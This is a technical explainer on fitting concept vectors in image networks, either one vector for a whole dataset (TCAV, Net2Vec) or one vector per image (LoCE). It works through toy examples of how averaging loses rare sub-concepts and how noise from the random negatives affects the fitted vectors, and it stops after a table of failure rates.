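# Concept vectors fitted to a whole dataset or to single images, and what averaging discards

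## What a concept vector is, and the two ways to fit one

A concept vector is a list of weights that connects a human idea, such as "car" or "striped", with the numbers inside a neural network. Multiplying those numbers by the weights and adding the results gives a score for the presence of the idea. Researchers use concept vectors to find out whether a trained image network holds any information about wheels, for example, where in the network that information is, and how far the network's representation of cars differs from its representation of trucks. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods in this area, most of which look for one representation of a concept that holds for a whole dataset. A smaller group of methods fits a separate vector to each image, which produces hundreds of vectors for the single concept "car".

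### From a photograph to a score

A network trained to recognise objects processes a photograph in stages called layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before it. The numbers that a layer produces for a photograph are its activations. In a convolutional network, they form a stack of grids called channels. A layer might have 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 positions. One channel may have high values wherever the photograph contains something dark and round, and another wherever it contains a strong horizontal edge.

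The values of all 256 channels at one of the 169 positions form a list called an activation pixel. It describes one patch of the photograph, but only roughly, because in the deeper layers each position also takes in much of the area around the patch. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, produce a list of vectors for patches instead of a stack of grids. *GCPV* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) covers only convolutional networks, but the later journal version puts a transformer's vectors back in the places of their patches and treats the result in the same way.

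A concept here is a property or kind of object that people can name and label in images. People label each image either with a single yes or no for the whole photograph or with a mask. For the concept "car", the mask is a second image of the same size that has the value 1 wherever the photograph shows a car and 0 everywhere else. The context is everything outside the mask, such as the road, the shop fronts or a cyclist.

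A linear classifier links the two. It gives each channel *k* a weight *v<sub>k</sub>*, multiplies the activation *a<sub>k</sub>* by it, and sums:

$$s = v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 + \dots + v_{256}a_{256}$$

The classifier outputs "car" if the score *s* exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the classifier's weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the resulting list of weights is the concept vector. The network itself doesn't change. Each activation pixel is a point in a 256-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space with a flat boundary, and the concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary.

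The classifier is simple because a more powerful one could derive the concept from scraps of information in the layer, and its success would then tell us little about how the layer arranges that information. It uses a weighted sum over channels, rather than a single "car channel", because a concept may be spread over several channels. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that this must be true of at least some concepts, since a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts that a network may need to interpret a complicated scene. A good classifier shows that the information can be read from the layer, but the network may not use that information to compute its own answer.

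### Deciding whether and marking where

There are two tasks for which one can train such a classifier, and the vectors that result are not of the same shape.

One task is to decide whether an image contains the concept at all. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which trains a linear classifier to separate, for example, photographs of striped things from random photographs. The classifier's input is the whole layer, so it has one weight for every channel at every position, or 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 weights in the example above.

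The other task is to mark where in the image the concept is. Net2Vec, the method of Fong and Vedaldi, classifies each activation pixel separately and uses the same 256 weights at every position. The 169 scores make a small map, which one enlarges and compares with the mask. (The division between the two methods is not perfectly clean: Fong and Vedaldi also fitted vectors for whole-image decisions, by first averaging each channel over all positions.)

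Masks take more work to prepare than whole-image labels. Of the 1,189 concepts that Fong and Vedaldi took from a public collection of labelled images, only 682 had masks. The collection has only whole-image labels for scenes and for textures such as "striped". But masks make it possible to fit a concept vector to one image by training a classifier. A whole-image label makes a photograph a single training example, and no one can fit a useful classifier to one example with nothing to contrast it with. A mask turns the same photograph into 169 examples, some labelled as car and some not.

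The usual measure of how well a vector marks a concept is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the classifier's mask and the labelled mask divided by the total area they cover. If the labelled car covers 12 positions, the classifier marks 10, and 8 of these lie on the car, the masks together cover 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 positions, and the IoU is 8/14, or about 0.57. Perfect agreement gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. The proportion of correct positions is an unsuitable measure because it can be high even when the classifier misses the concept entirely. If a distant car fills 5 of 169 positions, a classifier that never marks anything is right at 97% of them, but its IoU is 0.

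Fong and Vedaldi define two ways to calculate IoU for more than one image. The first calculates the IoU of each image separately. The second adds up the shared areas of all images, adds up the covered areas, and divides the total shared area by the total covered area. The results can differ widely. Suppose a near car has a shared area of 80 and a covered area of 100, while a distant car has 0 and 5 because the classifier missed it altogether. The separate IoUs are 0.8 and 0, with a mean of 0.4. The pooled IoU is 80/105, or 0.76, even though the classifier failed on half of the images. Large objects dominate a pooled IoU, so a comparison between concept vectors means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

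### One vector for all images, or one for each

Write *x* for an image, *c<sub>x</sub>* for its mask, and *P(v; x)* for the map of scores that the weights *v* produce on it, enlarged to the size of the mask. Let *L* be a loss, a number that grows as the map and the mask disagree. Fitting one vector to the whole dataset *X* means finding the weights with the smallest total loss:

$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{x \in X} L\big(P(v;x),\, c_x\big)$$

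Fitting a vector to each image means dropping the sum and solving the problem afresh every time:

$$v(x) = \arg\min_{v} L\big(P(v;x),\, c_x\big)$$

Solving the first problem gives a jointly fitted vector, the kind Net2Vec produces. Solving the second gives per-image vectors, which Mikriukov and colleagues call local concept embeddings (LoCEs) in the journal version of their work. An image with three cars still yields one vector, because the mask covers all three.

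The two formulas differ only by a summation sign, but the resulting vectors capture different distinctions. A jointly fitted vector captures what distinguishes cars from any background in the dataset, including backgrounds where a given car would never appear. A per-image vector captures what distinguishes one car from the background in its own image. Mikriukov and colleagues give the example of a cat on a sofa. If only the sofa is behind the cat, whatever distinguishes fur from upholstery may be enough to pick out the cat, but fur helps much less if there is also a dog on the sofa.

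A toy case shows the difference with two channels, one that responds to wheels and one that responds to shiny surfaces. Every car has the activations (1, 1). In one photograph the car stands on grass, which activates neither channel (0, 0). In another it stands in front of a shop window, which has no wheels but is very shiny (0, 3). The target score is 1 for car and 0 for everything else. For the grass photograph, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and a least-squares fit that starts from zero divides the weight evenly between the channels. For the window photograph, all the weight must go to the wheel channel, because the shine channel also responds to the window. The table also gives the joint fit to both photographs and the plain mean of the two per-image vectors.

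| Vector | Weight on wheels | Weight on shine | Score of a car | Score of the shop window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image, car on grass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Per-image, car before window | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jointly fitted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

The vector fitted only to the grass photograph separates the car from the background perfectly there, but it fails on the photograph in front of the shop, where it scores the window higher than the car. It fails because it was fitted against only one background. However, it retains the information that shine was a reliable sign of a car in the grass photograph, which the jointly fitted vector has lost.

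The last two rows are easy to confuse because the jointly fitted vector and the averaged vector are both global, meaning that each is a single list of weights meant to hold for the whole dataset. But with a threshold of one half, the averaged vector marks the shop window as car, and the jointly fitted vector does not. The joint fit had to work for both photographs, so it gave shine no weight. The average keeps part of the weight that shine received in the grass photograph, where using shine caused no errors.

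For a squared-error loss one can say exactly how the two are related. Put the activation pixels of image *x* into a matrix *A<sub>x</sub>*, one row for each position, and let *G<sub>x</sub>* = *A<sub>x</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*A<sub>x</sub>*. This square matrix records how strongly each channel fires in the image and which channels fire together. The jointly fitted vector then satisfies

$$\Big(\sum_{x} G_x\Big)\, v = \sum_{x} G_x\, v(x)$$

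The joint fit is therefore a kind of weighted average of the per-image vectors. An image in which a channel fires strongly has a large influence on that channel's weight, which is how one bright shop window could outweigh the grass. The plain mean weights every image equally. The two agree if all the per-image vectors are equal, or if *G<sub>x</sub>* is the same (and invertible) for every image, but real photographs rarely meet either condition. Net2Vec and LoCE use a different loss, for which no such simple formula holds, but the reason for the disagreement still applies. Mikriukov and colleagues warn that the mean of their vectors should not be expected to reproduce the Net2Vec solution exactly. They write that this would require placing each object before randomised backgrounds, which would make the images somewhat less realistic.

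When comparing "local" with "global" vectors, it matters how the global vector was made. If it was fitted jointly, both the fitting method and the number of vectors have changed, and either could explain a difference in IoU. An averaged vector (GloCE in the LoCE work) isolates the effect of averaging because it is the mean of the same per-image vectors it is compared with. A cluster vector (SGloCE) falls between the per-image vectors and the full average, since it is the mean of a group of similar per-image vectors. Averaging also lets one go back and check how widely the per-image vectors were scattered, which a joint fit doesn't allow because it never computes them.

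### A short history

Fitting one vector per image is about as old as the best-known global methods. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) wanted to detect networks that get the right answer from the wrong part of an image. They trained a network to recognise attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick" on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For each photograph and attribute, they computed the gradient of the attribute's score, which measures how much a small change in each activation would change the score. Near any one image, the network is almost linear, so the gradient can serve as a vector of weights for that image. They applied the same filter to all images to keep only a small set of useful activations.

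These vectors need no masks, but they exist only for attributes that the network already has among its outputs. They also describe what changes the network's answer, while a fitted vector describes what one can read out of a layer. Zhang and colleagues compared the vectors within each photograph instead of averaging them into a global vector. They took the cosine between the vectors of two attributes (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) and studied how the cosines were distributed over the training images. They suspected a fault where the distribution clashed with common sense, for example by linking "smiling" to "black hair". "Wearing lipstick" was among the four most suspect attributes, although the network's error rate on it was 8.1%, below the average of 11.1%. They mentioned that one might cluster the gradients of different images into several "local modes", but did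 not pursue the idea.

In her review, Schwalbe lists this work as "local CAVs", next to one other method that yields a vector for each image, Attacking for Interpretability (Wu and colleagues, 2020). That method compares how the network behaves on an image and on a deliberately disturbed copy. Neither method trains a classifier on the mask of a single image.

Mikriukov and colleagues took that step in November 2023 and published the journal version in 2025. They kept the Net2Vec idea of rebuilding a mask from a weighted sum of channels, but applied it to one image at a time and then studied the resulting collection of vectors. They argue that global methods assume a network represents all instances of a concept in much the same way, so that the per-image vectors would cluster around a single point and one vector could stand for them all. The per-image vectors make it possible to check this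 assumption, and for "car" they formed separate groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars.

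## Fitting one vector to the whole dataset

Whether a single vector can represent every "car" depends on where the activations of cars lie and on the formula used to compute the vector. Several common formulas can give quite different directions for the same activations, and one vector may reflect a rare kind of car that another misses.

### From examples to a vector

Kim and colleagues begin with positive examples, which are images that show the concept. The images need not come from the network's training data, and the concept need not be one of the network's outputs. For some experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

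The analyst then chooses negative examples, usually random images, and this choice affects what the vector means. In many experiments, Kim and colleagues instead used dotted and meshed textures as the negative examples for "striped". The resulting vector represents how stripes differ from other textures, which may not be how they differ from photographs in general.

The third choice is the layer. Networks tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and more abstract concepts closer to the output. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, expect a concept to split into sub-concepts especially in shallow layers, where the network has not yet merged the concept's variants.

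Finally, the analyst runs all the images through the network, records the layer's activations, and fits the vector. The fit produces a vector even when the positive examples have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with new random negatives. They accept a concept only if its TCAV score, which measures how the network's output responds to the concept, differs consistently from chance.

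### Three formulas and two directions

Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the activations of example *i*, and let the label *t<sub>i</sub>* be +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. TCAV takes the weights of a linear classifier, which form the normal of its boundary. One such classifier is ridge regression, which predicts the label from the activations of *n* examples:

$$h_{\text{class}} = \arg\min_{h,\,b} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(t_i - h^{\mathsf T}a_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$$

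The constant *b* sets the threshold, and *λ* penalizes large weights. TCAV more often uses support vector machines or logistic regression, which measure the errors differently but also fit weights to separate the two classes.

The second formula needs no optimisation. It subtracts the mean activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones:

$$h_{\text{diff}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The third comes from Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*. Their pattern-based vector reverses the classifier's task and predicts the activations from the label:

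$$h_{\text{pattern}} = \arg\min_{h,\,b} \sum_i \big\lVert a_i - t_i h - b \big\rVert^2 = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

Here *b* is a vector with one constant per channel. Pahde and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no labels this formula reduces to the difference of means, up to a constant factor that depends on how one codes the labels. So the three formulas give only two directions. The pattern formula becomes a separate method when the labels are graded or when the analyst adds a constraint, such as requiring most weights to be zero.

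The two directions are related. For ridge regression,

$$h_{\text{class}} \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and *S* is the average covariance within the classes, which records how positive examples differ from each other and how negative examples differ from each other. The classifier thus starts from the difference of means and gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary. A large *λ* weakens this correction, and with a very large one the classifier has practically the same direction as the difference of means.

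Suppose a car adds 1 to the first of two channels, and the brightness *e* of the photograph adds *e* to both. Cars then lie at (1 + *e*, *e*) and background at (*e*, *e*). If brightness has the same distribution in both classes, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is the change that a car makes. But using this vector as weights gives a car a score of 1 + *e* and background a score of *e*, so a bright background can score higher than a dark car. The weights (1, −1) cancel the brightness and score every car 1 and every background 0. Training a classifier will produce these weights even though the second channel contains no information about cars, so the −1 does not mean that cars suppress that channel.

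Pahde and colleagues call such unrelated variation a distractor. To measure its effect, they printed timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and exchanged body parts of computer-generated birds. They could then find each concept's true direction by comparing each image with a version that lacked the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image network, the pattern-based vector had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the normal to a support vector machine's decision boundary did, although the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the channels before the fit brought the normal closer to the true direction, but the pattern-based vector was still closer.

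The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because the average change between paired images is itself a difference of means. A timestamp also varies much less than a car does, so the experiments hardly test concepts with several sub-concepts. Still, they give a reason to use a classifier to detect a concept and a difference of means to estimate how adding the concept changes the activations on average.

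In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still use the simplest formula. They use other models to propose concepts such as "yellow beak" and to cut out the matching image segments. Each concept's vector is the mean for its own segments minus the mean for segments of other concepts. They prefer this to a classifier because, according to earlier work they cite, classifiers are more sensitive to outliers and to the choice of examples.

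### Fitting to positions instead of images

Net2Vec, the method of Fong and Vedaldi, uses activation pixels as its examples, so a single photograph supplies both positive and negative ones. The fit starts with a vector *v* and converts each score in the enlarged map to a number between 0 and 1. It then adds up the disagreement between maps and masks over all photographs and changes *v* slightly to reduce the total. Repeating this many times gives the jointly fitted vector.

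Each position is a separate example in the fit, so large objects count for more. Suppose half of the photographs show a near car that covers 80 positions and half show a distant car that covers 5. Distant cars then supply only 5 of every 85 car positions, about 6%. Net2Vec weights its loss to compensate for the scarcity of car positions relative to background, but near cars still influence the fit far more than distant ones. If no single vector works well for both groups, the fit will tend to favour the near cars. A sub-concept can therefore appear in many images and still have little influence on the fit.

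### A concept that consists of two groups

As an artificial example, suppose a layer has two channels and all background examples lie very close to (0, 0). Of the cars, 90% are nearby and lie close to (4, 0), while the other 10% are distant and lie close to (0, 4). The two groups activate different channels, and both lie far from the background examples.

The mean of all cars is 0.9 × (4, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 4) = (3.6, 0.4). Since the background has mean (0, 0), this is also the difference of means. Its cosine is 0.99 with the direction of the near cars and 0.11 with that of the distant cars. A detector based on this vector also needs a threshold, and a natural choice is halfway between the mean score of the cars and that of the background. The table compares this detector with a classifier with direction (1, 1).

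| Vector | Score of background | Score of near cars | Score of distant cars | Halfway threshold | Cars found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (3.6, 0.4) | 0 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 6.56 | 90% |
| Classifier (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 100% |

With the difference of means, the detector misses every distant car. Its recall (the share of cars it finds) is 90%, the same as if it missed one car in ten at random, so recall alone doesn't reveal this failure. By the same calculation, the smaller group falls below the threshold whenever it makes up less than about 29% of the cars.

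A lower threshold would help here only because the clusters are tight. Along the vector, the distant cars lie 0.44 from the background, compared with 4 in the original space. If the activations scattered by half a unit in every direction, many distant cars would be indistinguishable from background along the vector, though still clearly separate in the original space.

The classifier does better because it depends less on the proportions. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and in this example that boundary has the normal (1, 1) whether distant cars make up 10% of the cars or 1%. Unpenalised least squares gives the same direction. In the formula with *S*, the main variation within the class "car" is the difference between near and distant cars, so the classifier gives that direction no weight. It detects both groups but scores them alike, so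 someone who has only this vector can't tell that there are two groups.

Two ordinary choices can take away the classifier's advantage. One is a strong penalty. With equal numbers of car and background examples, the ridge classifier loses the distant cars at the halfway threshold once *λ* exceeds about 1.2. The other is a very large number of negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study penalised logistic regression with a fixed set of *n*<sub>+</sub> concept examples and ever more random ones. From their equations for the limit it follows that the vector *β* satisfies

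$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta^{\mathsf T}z}\,z\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta^{\mathsf T}z}\big]} = \mu_+ - \frac{\lambda}{n_+}\,\beta$$

where *z* is the activation vector of a random example. The left side is a weighted mean of the random examples, with more weight on those that score highly. On the right, only the mean and the number of the concept examples appear. Two concepts with the same mean and the same number of examples would get the same vector, even if one formed a single tight cluster and the other two distant ones. If the random examples scatter equally in all directions around (0, 0) with a normal distribution, the vector for the cars points exactly along (3.6, 0.4), so logistic regression ends up with the difference of means. For groups this far from the background, the limit is remote: with a standard deviation of 1 per channel, it requires thousands of random examples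 for every car.

Both formulas fail when the cars are split evenly between opposite sides of the background. Suppose half of the cars lie at (4, 0) and half at (−4, 0), with the background still at (0, 0). The mean of the cars is now (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No linear classifier can separate the classes either. For any weights, the background's score is exactly halfway between the scores of the two groups of cars, so if both groups exceed a threshold, the background does too. A curved boundary could separate them. Many networks don't produce negative activations, but the same problem occurs with half of the cars at (0, 0), half at (8, 0), and the background at (4, 0).

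A single vector may therefore miss a sub-concept, merge it with another, or cancel both, depending on where the groups lie and on the formula used to fit the vector. A poor detection score can reveal cancellation, but merging is harder to notice because detection may be perfect.

### Why random subsets do not bring the rare group back

A global method can also produce many vectors, if one fits it repeatedly to random subsets of the images. One might hope that some of these vectors would represent near cars and others distant cars. Mikriukov and colleagues calculate how likely this is for 100 images of a concept, of which 10 belong to a rare sub-concept. If one draws 10 images at random, the probability that exactly *k* of them are rare is

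$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{90}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

The probability of drawing all ten rare images is about 6 in 100 trillion. If seven are enough for the vector to represent the sub-concept, the probability rises to about 8 in 10 million.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the strict requirement of seven out of ten. By the same formula, a third of all subsets contain no rare image, 94% contain at most two, and only about one in 31,000 has a majority of rare images. In the two-channel example, a subset with two distant cars has a difference of means of (3.2, 0.8), which misses the distant cars at the halfway threshold. Vectors from the 6% of subsets with three or more can just detect them, but nearly all of these vectors still point mainly towards the near cars. The subset vectors form one cloud around (3.6, 0.4) instead of two clusters.

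Mikriukov and colleagues add that the probabilities fall further as the dataset grows, which is true if the subsets grow in proportion. If the subsets stay at ten images and the rare share stays at 10%, the probability of drawing seven or more rare images rises slightly, to about 9 in a million for a very large dataset. In both cases, random sampling is very unlikely to find a group that nobody has identified. An analyst who already knows that distant cars are a separate group can select them and fit a vector to them.

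Averaging over smaller subsets discards less. With one image per subset, there is no averaging over images, and in the example 90% of the vectors would lie at (4, 0) and 10% at (0, 4). Mikriukov and colleagues chose subsets of size one for this reason. They consider even 50 to 100 images enough to average out the smaller sub-concepts, because a linear model changes little from one random sample to another.

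### Noise from the random negatives

Vectors for the same concept also differ for a reason that has nothing to do with sub-concepts. Each new set of random negatives gives a slightly different fit. Wenkmann and Garreau measure this by keeping the concept examples fixed, drawing *N* random negatives again and again, and adding up the variances of all the vector's entries. For the difference of means, the result is exact:

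$$\operatorname{Var}(h_{\text{diff}}) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

The numerator is the total variance of the random examples' activations, so doubling the number of random examples halves the variance of the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under some technical conditions and for large *N*, the variance also falls in proportion to 1/*N* for logistic regression and for the hinge loss, the error measure used in support vector machines.

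They then tested this on images, tables, text and combined image-text models, with *N* between 10 and 300. For each *N* they computed 50 vectors, and they repeated the whole experiment ten times. They fitted the results with curves of the form *a*/*N* + *b*, where *b* is the part that doesn't shrink as *N* grows. The table gives the values of these curves for one layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".

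| Formula | Variance at *N* = 10 | Variance at *N* = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Hinge loss | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

An exact 1/*N* law would give a 30-fold reduction in variance. The difference of means comes fairly close, but the variance hardly falls for the hinge loss, the default in the original TCAV software. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly 1/*N* for every formula, yet for the hinge loss on these images, the constant *b* accounts for nearly all of the variance at *N* = 300. Some of that constant may come from randomness in the training procedure itself.

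For a stable direction, they recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as is practical. They also cite other researchers' measurement that it is about 46 times faster to compute than a logistic regression. But a stable vector does not necessarily cover the whole concept. In the two-channel example, more negatives would give a more precise estimate of (3.6, 0.4), which misses the distant cars. Their tests on tabular data show a similar trade-off for logistic regression. A stronger penalty makes the vector more stable, but it also moves the classifier towards the difference of means.

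The variance formula doesn't account for how the concept examples differ from each other, so a concept with one tight cluster and a concept with two distant clusters would have exactly the same variance. This makes the variance a clean measure of estimation noise, but a low value is no evidence that all cars have similar representations. Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets generally stabilise the vector, but this too concerns only how precisely one knows the average.

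Adding images reduces estimation noise but not the real variation among the examples. In the two-channel example, the total variance of the cars around their mean is 0.1 × 0.9 × 32 = 2.88. The mean of ten independently drawn cars has a tenth of that variance, and the mean of a thousand has a thousandth, but the cars are still just as far apart. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept had low cosine similarity when the examples came from different datasets. If the datasets show different kinds of cars or different surroundings, drawing more images from each will not make the vectors converge.

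To separate the two effects, one can first redraw the negatives while keeping the positive examples fixed, which shows the noise from the negatives alone. One can then replace the positive examples while keeping the negatives fixed. If the vectors still differ when both sets are large, the groups of positive examples probably differ in a real way. But this comparison works only if the groups differ in composition. Two large random samples of cars both contain about 10% distant cars, so their vectors will agree closely, and comparing them won't reveal that distant cars exist.

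## Fitting one vector to each image

Mikriukov and colleagues fit one vector to each photograph to keep rare cars separate from common ones. Their method, LoCE (local concept embedding), modifies the Net2Vec procedure. A single photograph contains little data, so whether the fit works can depend on the starting weights and the mask's resolution.

### From a photograph to its vector

The analyst picks a layer, runs the photograph through the network once, and records the layer's activations. The rest of the procedure uses only these activations and the mask:

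1. Set the weights, one per channel, to zero.
2. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results to get one map of scores.
3. Rescale the map and the mask to 100 × 100 cells.
4. Apply the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) to each cell, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.
5. Compare the result with the mask and adjust the weights to improve the agreement.
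6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 50 rounds.

The optimiser AdamW adjusts the weights with a learning rate of 0.1. It scales each weight's step separately, so one round typically changes a weight by 0.1 or less, and few weights end up much larger than 5.

A cell counts as car if its score is above zero, which corresponds to a value above 0.5 after the sigmoid. The classifier has no adjustable threshold, so in networks whose activations are never negative, background cells can score below zero only if some of the channels active there have negative weights.

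The original Net2Vec procedure differs from LoCE in more than the number of images. Fong and Vedaldi first replace each activation with 1 if it exceeds a threshold for its channel and 0 otherwise, while LoCE uses the activations themselves. They also use a different optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001 and go through the dataset 30 times in batches of 64 images. Any of these choices may contribute to differences between a per-image vector and an original Net2Vec vector.

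For a vision transformer, the analyst first has to rebuild the grid, because the transformer outputs one list of numbers per image patch, row by row. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, ViT-B-16 divides a photograph into 14 × 14 patches, so each run of 14 lists forms one row of the grid, starting from the top. Each list has 768 numbers, which take the place of channels. Mikriukov and colleagues discard any list that belongs to no patch, such as the one ViT uses for classification. The positions in this grid are only approximate, because a transformer can pass information between any two patches. The method can't be applied to the later layers of the object detector DETR, which have one list per candidate object instead of one per patch.

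### Equal weight for object and background

Step 5 needs a measure of agreement. Write *P<sub>ij</sub>* for the score of a cell, *c<sub>ij</sub>* for its value in the mask (1 for car, 0 for background), |*c*| for the number of car cells, and *hw* for the number of all cells, here 10,000. The measure is

$$A = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\alpha\,\sigma(P_{ij})\,c_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\big(1-\sigma(P_{ij})\big)(1-c_{ij})\Big), \qquad \alpha = 1-\frac{|c|}{hw}$$

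The first term is large if car cells have high values, and the second is large if background cells have low ones. The weight *α* compensates for the difference in area between the car and the background. If a car covers 500 of the 10,000 cells, *α* is 0.95, so each car cell has weight 0.95 and each background cell 0.05. The total weight is then 475 for both the car (500 × 0.95) and the background (9,500 × 0.05).

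With *f* for the share of the image that the car covers, the formula simplifies to

$$A = f(1-f)\big(1 + m_{\text{car}} - m_{\text{background}}\big)$$

where *m* is the mean value after the sigmoid. The factor in front is fixed for a given photograph. Fitting a per-image vector thus means making the mean value on the car as much higher than the mean value on the background as possible.

Fong and Vedaldi calculate *α* once, from the average size of the concept in the training set, while LoCE recalculates it for every photograph. A distant car therefore has as much weight in the fit to its photograph as a nearby car has in the fit to another.

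The fit should maximise *A*, which rises with agreement, but Mikriukov and colleagues print the formula as a loss to be minimised. In the example, a perfect map gives *A* = 0.095 and a perfectly inverted map gives 0, so minimising *A* would produce a vector that marks the background. Fong and Vedaldi print the same sum with a minus sign in front. Mikriukov and colleagues probably left the sign out only in print, since LoCE's masks match their targets far too well for a fit in the wrong direction. An implementation based on the printed formula needs to maximise *A* or add the minus sign.

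The measure resembles cross-entropy, the standard loss for such classifiers, but lacks the logarithms, so a badly misclassified cell has much less effect on the fit. If a car cell has a score of −5, cross-entropy pulls the score upwards with a strength of 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. The strength here is only 0.007 (before the weighting by *α*), because the sigmoid is almost flat at −5. The fit can therefore get stuck while some cells are still clearly misclassified. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is no longer convex, so an optimiser may stop at a solution that is not the best one. They kept the loss to stay comparable with Net2Vec and suggest cross-entropy as an alternative.

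Starting from zero reduces this risk. Every cell then has the value 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and the fit improves fastest in the direction of the difference of means within the photograph, which is the mean activation of the car minus that of the background. AdamW's first step uses only the signs of this difference, so it adds 0.1 to the weight of every channel that is more active on the car and subtracts 0.1 from the others.

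It is less clear when the fit stops. If a vector separates the car from the background perfectly, doubling all its weights pushes the values closer to 0 and 1 and improves *A*. No best vector exists in that case, and the length of the result depends on when the fit stops. Longer vectors have more influence on the mean. For example, the mean of (3, −3) and (−1, 1) is (1, −1), which points in the same direction as the first vector.

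Mikriukov and colleagues consider a linear classifier too simple to overfit a single photograph. This is doubtful for ViT, because the fit has 768 weights for only 196 patches. If the patch activations are linearly independent, there are weights that reproduce any mask drawn along patch borders, even a random one. Fifty rounds may not be enough to find them, but a good match on the photograph used for the fit is still weak evidence that the layer represents cars.

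### Two photographs that need opposite weights

Suppose a layer has two channels and each of two photographs has four positions. In a photograph of a car on a road, the weights (1, −1) separate the car from the road. In a photograph of a car against the sky, the opposite weights, (−1, 1), separate the car from the sky.

| Photograph | Activation pixel | Label | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (−1, 1) |
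|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | car | 2 | −2 |
| First | (2, 1) | car | 1 | −1 |
| First | (1, 3) | road | −2 | 2 |
| First | (0, 2) | road | −2 | 2 |
| Second | (1, 3) | car | −2 | 2 |
| Second | (1, 2) | car | −1 | 1 |
| Second | (3, 0) | sky | 3 | −3 |
| Second | (2, 0) | sky | 2 | −2 |

LoCE finds these directions almost at once. In the first photograph, the car's mean activations are (2.5, 1) and the road's are (0.5, 2.5). The first channel is more active on the car and the second on the road, so after one round the weights are (0.1, −0.1). In the second photograph they are (−0.1, 0.1). Later rounds lengthen the vectors and adjust their directions.

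Each vector labels every position correctly in the photograph it was fitted to and incorrectly in the other. The mean of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0), which scores every position zero and so marks no car in either photograph.

A joint fit can't classify every position correctly either, because the activation pixel (1, 3) is road in the first photograph and car in the second. Even a curved boundary would get one of the two wrong. But the joint fit does much better than the mean. With weights (2, 3) and a threshold of 6.5, it correctly classifies seven of the eight positions, all but the road pixel (1, 3). If the threshold must be zero, as in LoCE, the best possible result is six out of eight, for instance with weights (−1, 4). A mean of zero therefore doesn't prove that a concept has no usable global vector.

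To find cars in new photographs, Mikriukov and colleagues recommend averaging groups of similar vectors first.

### When the fit fails

Mikriukov and colleagues tested LoCE on six networks, four classifiers and two object detectors. Of the classifiers, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are convolutional, and ViT and SWIN are transformers. Of the detectors, YOLOv5 is convolutional, and DETR combines a convolutional network with a transformer. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, where most photographs show one main object, and the detectors on MS COCO, which contains cluttered everyday scenes.

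The main test set has 3,212 masks from 2,382 MS COCO photographs, in 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals. Each mask covers all objects of one category in one photograph. A second set, from PASCAL VOC, has 2,147 masks in 20 categories and simpler scenes. The third has 165 photographs of capybaras, an animal absent from the networks' training data, with masks drawn by hand. None of the sets covers medical, satellite or industrial images. Paulke, Hansen and colleagues have since applied LoCE to networks trained without labels on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes (*Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*).

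Mikriukov and colleagues chose the settings by fitting vectors to 950 MS COCO masks, 50 per category, in five to eight layers of each network. They counted a fit as a failure if its IoU was exactly zero, meaning it marked no part of the object. The table averages their failure rates over the tested layers of each network.

| Network | Start at one, 100 × 100 | Start at zero, 50 × 50 | Start at zero, 100 × 100 | Start at zero, 200 × 200 |
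|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 9.4% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet | 7.0% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| DETR | 43.2% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
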